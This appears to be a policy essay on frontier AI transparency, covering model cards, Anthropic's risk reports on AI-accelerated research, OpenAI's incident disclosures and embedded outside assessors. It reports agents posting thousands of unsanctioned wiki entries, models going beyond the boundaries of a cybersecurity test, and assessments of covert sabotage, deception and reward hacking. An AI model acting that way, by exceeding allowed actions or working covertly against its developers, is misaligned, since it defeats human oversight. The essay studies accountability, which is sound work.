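The same problem affects most comparisons between companies. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, tried to fit the evidence for each recent model into a space the size of a playing card. They gathered about 476,000 words from 22 model and system cards. The companies often tested different things. Even when they used the same benchmark, they sometimes ran different versions or subsets of it, or gave the model different tools or more reasoning effort. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its "most aligned model", which is much harder to compare across companies than a mathematics score.

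Fuller methods sections would solve only part of this. Campsie and colleagues point out that companies often write their own tests because the public ones no longer measure the risks they care about. Models also score near the maximum on many older benchmarks, and replacing these with harder tests prevents comparison with earlier models. But if companies stated the test conditions in every card, researchers could at least identify the few comparable results and leave out the rest.

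### A decision a regulator could not take

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company thinks self-improving AI may start to become a problem at "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic told the public that its models had not reached this threshold, though it was "less confident" in that assessment.

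*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with a private one that Anthropic had also written. Anthropic publicly acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

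In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

A regulator would have needed the private version in August to decide whether to ask for extra precautions before Anthropic used these models to build their successors. The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but omitted the doubt attached to it, so it gave a regulator little reason to act. The public sentence could also have misled legislators, since Singer and colleagues list self-improving AI among the problems California still has to deal with. METR published its review on 5 November, almost twelve weeks after the risk report and four days before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2.

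### Risk reports on unreleased models

Despite that omission, Anthropic disclosed in its 186-page August report two models that no system card covered. Both were successors to Claude Mythos 5, called Model 1 and Model 2. Its staff "heavily used" Model 2, the stronger one, to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. Anthropic judged Model 2 a "noticeable improvement" on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, though a smaller advance than Mythos Preview had been in April.

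The practice began in 2025 with a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR read drafts with and without the redactions and obtained further non-public evidence. As a result, Anthropic revised its report and METR revised its review several times.

Outside review has had some effect since then. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim about automated research. METR then updated its review to account for planned changes, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version to match. Without a reviewer who had seen the underlying evidence, the weaker argument might have stayed in the report.

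Anthropic publishes these reports voluntarily, every three to six months, so a new model could be used internally for months before the public learns that it exists. California requires summaries of internal risk assessments, but only its emergency office sees them.

For other developers, the nearest equivalent is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside the companies act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had not redacted anything important to its conclusions. The study gives outsiders one evaluator's assessment of four companies, which separate system cards cannot provide. But it covers only one month, and xAI did not take part.

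### Incidents that companies disclose by choice

On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. Its leadership had known about it for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

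No law clearly required OpenAI to report the thousands of stray posts on a dormant wiki. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the posts don't fit either category well. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune that the American transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover these events" and called for lawmakers to expand them. The reporting thresholds in these laws depend mainly on harm, but an episode that hurts nobody can still show that a company has lost track of what its agents are doing. Other developers could use reports of such episodes to check their own systems.

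OpenAI had disclosed some incidents before this. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside testing partners had found cases where its models went beyond the intended boundaries of a cybersecurity test. After the wiki episode it promised a framework for reporting misbehaviour during training, testing and deployment. It has since disclosed six incidents and set voluntary deadlines for reporting new ones.

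This covers events that the law does not, and critics can hold OpenAI to a published deadline. But no regulator can fine the company for missing a deadline it set itself, and outsiders have no list of incidents to compare with the six. Nightingale found the wiki posts because they were on a public website with an edit history. Outsiders have no such record when an agent misbehaves on a company's own servers.

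### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised the same. Both companies also signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given this access to a team from METR. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and less freedom to publish than METR.

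Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

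OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their work and terms vary considerably. The table is based on the assessors' announcements and on the documents quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | Subject | Staff and time | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How much AI speeds up research; other risk assessments | Six people, ongoing | Its conclusions, after redactions by Anthropic |
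| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would catch them | Six people, four months | Two reports, after redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December 2026 | One report, after redactions, with no results for internal-only models |
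| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training by reward | Not established | Not established |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Not established | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce will also examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, the kind outsiders know least about, but it cannot publish those results.

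OpenAI also limits what its assessors can learn from staff and publish. Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. It cannot publish information from those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who uncovered the wiki episode, saying that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She thinks this access matters because employees "tell you what you're missing". None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

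OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors, because OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's promise. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo has said that OpenAI narrowed the pilot, and Nightingale researchers warned that the limits could leave Apollo without a definitive finding.

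Companies can also delay findings. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes seven principles that OpenAI published in September. One of them gives a company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This is normal for security flaws, where early publication would help attackers. But for a finding about how a model behaves, the delay could mean that the public learns of it only after the launch.

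### Can a few trusted assessors replace publication?

The main argument for relying on assessors is that publication can never be enough. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many safety and security details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. Readers of a system card also cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Other industries handle this with auditors, who inspect private records and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on.

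Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. The Hugging Face break-in happened much earlier in development, so such a test could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and a tester with access only to the model cannot examine those.

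METR's work at Anthropic is good evidence for this side. The public knows that Anthropic had doubts about the factor of two only because an outsider had read the private risk report. METR was also free to criticise the company in public and did so.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and to list much of the important evidence it could not discuss. Apollo Research, which negotiated a similar right at OpenAI, calls this "meta-transparency" in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Readers can then see how much they are taking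 on trust, but they still cannot check the reasoning.

METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. Some of these figures are well below a doubling and others are well above it. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. It acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other researchers, who never saw that evidence, might have interpreted it differently.

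Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, partly because it is not independent enough. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors can rely on a regulator's powers.

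Gyges wrote this seven weeks before METR published its criticism of the August report. That criticism shows that METR will contradict Anthropic on a matter of substance, but it doesn't refute the point about authority. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold, and the finding didn't require anyone to act.

Brundage and colleagues accept much of this criticism and propose rules to address it. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", whose standards would need government approval, could remove an auditor's accreditation. Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce contributed to the proposal. Their organisations would gain work from it, although the rules would also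 constrain them.

The proposal has four levels of assurance. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first, which is the best of current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI generally. They want the leading companies to reach the second soon. At that level, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's own statements and examine the whole organisation. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Any result would be conditional and would expire once its conditions no longer held. A model can change within days, and Transluce's pilot lasts only six weeks.

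To compare Gemini with Claude, a biosecurity researcher needs to know the conditions under which each model was tested. An auditor can confirm that each company tested its model properly, but even a perfect audit would not let the researcher make that comparison. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Transluce itself writes that embedded assessments "cannot supplant" other forms of public transparency. Most test conditions would be useless to an attacker, so confidentiality is a weak reason to show them only to an assessor.

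Regulators could benefit more, because they need a well-founded verdict and can keep secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted audit reports to company boards and in some cases to regulators. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but its published terms do not provide for giving a copy to California or any other government.
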